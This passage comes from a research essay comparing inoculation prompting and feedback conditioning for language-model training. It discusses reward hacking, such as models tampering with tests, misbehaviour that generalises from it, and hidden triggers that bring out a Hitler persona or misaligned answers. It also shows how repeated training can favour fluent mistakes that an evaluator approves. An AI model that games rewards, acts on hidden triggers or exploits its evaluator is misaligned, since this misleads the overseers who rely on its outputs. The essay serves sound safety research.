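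A rough formula explains the correlations. Let T₀ be how often the untrained model shows the trait under a normal prompt, Tₛ how often it shows the trait with the instruction, and T\* how often the training data reward it. After training with the instruction, the rate under a normal prompt is about

T₀ + k · (T\* − Tₛ)

where k measures how much of the change carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose that a model cheats on 5 percent of programming problems, or 80 percent when the instruction tells it to, and that every training example cheats. If k is 1, training raises cheating under normal prompts from 5 to 25 percent. If the instruction has no effect beforehand, training raises it to 100 percent. In a test with 32 combinations of traits and instructions, k was close to 1.

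The formula also predicts unwanted side effects. Wichers and colleagues tried to teach a model empathy without playfulness by asking for playful responses during training. But the instruction also made the untrained model more empathetic, so the model learned little of either trait.

### Reward hacking at Anthropic

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave elsewhere. Inoculation prompting cut this wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude (summarised in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) replicated both the spread of misbehaviour and the benefit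 of inoculation in an open-source environment, with four or five training runs for each setting.

MacDiarmid and colleagues used the same prompt to sample the outputs and to train on them. They also tried rewriting the prompts of finished attempts to permit hacking, then fine-tuning on the edited attempts. This didn't prevent the misalignment, especially in tests where the model acted as an agent. Feedback conditioning may have the same problem, because it also adds its labels after the fact. In the online version of Luo and colleagues' method, for instance, the model writes a bad answer when the prompt asks for a good one, and the answer receives an unfavourable critique only afterwards.

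### What the two methods share

Hindsight feedback conditioning and inoculation prompting both pair a bad output with text that explains it. Inoculation prompting can use one instruction for a whole dataset. As Wichers and colleagues point out, it doesn't require anyone to judge individual outputs, but the developer has to know in advance which behaviour to name.

Another difference is that an inoculation instruction works best if the model already responds to it, while a new reward token means nothing to the model at first. The token's Tₛ would therefore equal T₀ in the formula, and with k close to 1 the bad behaviour would carry over fully to prompts without the token. Feedback conditioning has to lower k by contrasting the labels, but the formula wasn't designed for data that mixes them. The large drop in accuracy after an unfavourable critique shows that this contrast can work, but only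 for prompts that carry one of the labels.

Models trained with inoculation prompting are meant to be used without the instruction, so tests of the method directly measure how they behave when the text that accounted for the bad output during training is missing. In feedback conditioning, the prompt normally contains a favourable label, which should give extra protection against bad outputs.

### When bad behaviour returns

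Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models can pass standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt resembles the training instruction. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 harmless examples. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a prompt used this format.

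They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten gave the name at most 1 percent of the time, though the inoculation failed in one model. With the instruction, the rate was close to 100 percent, far higher than without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but led others to give the name up to 90 percent of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could elicit the name. A different training instruction worked much better, and only close variants of it elicited the persona.

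A prompt can trigger bad outputs without mentioning anything bad. Models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt also gave misaligned answers after benign instructions to be truthful. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

A model can also learn a cue that nobody intended as a label. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on an unlabelled mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful conversations. It gave almost no misaligned answers under ordinary prompts, but the rate rose to 22.3 percent when the prompt asked for answers in a Python template. If the bad outputs used in feedback conditioning come mainly from one kind of prompt, the model could associate them with that kind of prompt as well as with the label.

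Dubiński and colleagues had models give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained GPT-4.1 on those answers with the instruction that had produced them. When they gave it the same instruction with unrelated questions, 11.6 percent of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own outputs, compared with 21.6 percent if it had trained on another model's. Prompts similar or opposite in meaning to the instruction caused no misalignment in the model trained on its own outputs. In DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training answers lowered the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. These results may partly explain why inoculation worked well at Anthropic, where models trained on their own outputs and reasoning.

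Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more willing to follow bad requests. Qwen 2.5, for example, cheated more on programming problems when told to and complied with more harmful requests of other kinds. The researchers suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses such requests.

Safety training can also make a model refuse the inoculation instruction, so the instruction has little inoculating effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many of its instructions failed to bring out the bad trait beforehand. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one instruction, and the best told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

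### Teaching the model when not to misbehave

Newer versions of inoculation prompting add contrast, which brings them closer to feedback conditioning. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses stratified inoculation prompting, which also trains the model with prompts that shouldn't elicit the bad trait, such as negated instructions and neutral text. Across six setups, leaving out the negated instructions increased leakage, the appearance of the trait under prompts that shouldn't elicit it.

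*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the instruction with a newly learned token. The table gives results for one of its tasks, averaged over three training runs. Leakage runs from 0 to 1, and retention measures how much of the wanted behaviour remains:

| Method | Leakage: Qwen | Gemma | OLMo | Retention: Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 | 0.769 | 0.425 | 89.7% | 94.5% | 49.5% |
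| Ordinary instruction | 0.285 | 0.194 | 0.424 | 19.3% | 14.3% | 25.8% |
| Stratified prompts | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.244 | 96.2% | 77.0% | 48.5% |
| New token | 0.119 | 0.120 | 0.216 | 98.5% | 89.2% | 48.8% |

The ordinary instruction reduced leakage in two models but also removed most of the wanted behaviour, and in OLMo it didn't reduce leakage at all. Stratified prompts did much better on both measures, and the new token did slightly better still. Contrast between prompts therefore seems to help tie a bad trait to its cue, which is encouraging for feedback conditioning, although some leakage remained in every case.

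### Bad outputs labelled "Good"

Labels separate bad outputs from good ones only if the evaluator identifies the bad ones. A bad output that the evaluator rates as good gets the favourable label, and the model learns to produce it when users ask for good work. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that Quark's models inherit the biases and limitations of the Perspective API. For example, an insult that the API gives a low toxicity score can end up in the top group.

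Repeated training can make such errors more common. Suppose that the reference model writes three summaries of the landlord post. One is accurate, one is about a rent increase, and one fluently states that the lease allows six weeks, when it really allows two. The evaluator rarely checks the lease and slightly prefers the fluent mistake. With perfect training on new samples in each round, the model's summaries change as follows:

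| Summary | Chance of approval | Reference model | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 20% | 68% | 78% | 58% |
| Misstates the lease | 95% | 5% | 18% | 22% | 42% |
| Rent increase | 5% | 75% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| *Share approved* | | *27%* | *79%* | *90%* | *92%* |

At first the accurate summary gains the most, because training removes the obvious mistake. Later the approval rate keeps rising slowly while accuracy falls. Repeated filtered training would produce the same figures.

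The risk is greater when the evaluator resembles the model it judges. Tayal and colleagues note in their survey that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. The evaluator may then miss the mistakes the model makes most often. A developer who knows about a blind spot could use inoculation prompting and name the mistake in the training prompts, but this doesn't help with mistakes nobody has noticed.

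### Does learning from critiques avoid reward hacking?

Luo and colleagues claim that a model trained on labelled bad outputs does produce them unasked. Their evidence is that GPT-5-nano scored GRPO's answers higher, even though the two methods reached similar accuracy. But GPT-5-nano scored answers that the models wrote during training, while Luo and colleagues measured accuracy on five separate tests. This weakens the comparison, because GRPO may have solved more of the training problems without doing better on the tests.

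The evaluator, GPT-5-nano, was also given the correct final answers, so a confident wrong answer had little chance of passing. Reward hacking is a greater danger when the evaluator has no correct answer to check against, and the experiment didn't test that case.

Theory gives no reason to expect the method to be immune to exploiting its evaluator either. The ideal feedback-conditional policy is also the solution to a reinforcement learning problem with a KL penalty. The penalty limits how far one round can exploit the evaluator, but further rounds weaken that limit. In Luo and colleagues' model, for example, praise for conciseness made answers shorter and shorter. The method may still exploit an evaluator more slowly than GRPO, which would be useful. A better test would give both methods an evaluator with a known flaw, such as a preference for a certain phrase, and compare how often each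 model uses the phrase at the same level of accuracy.
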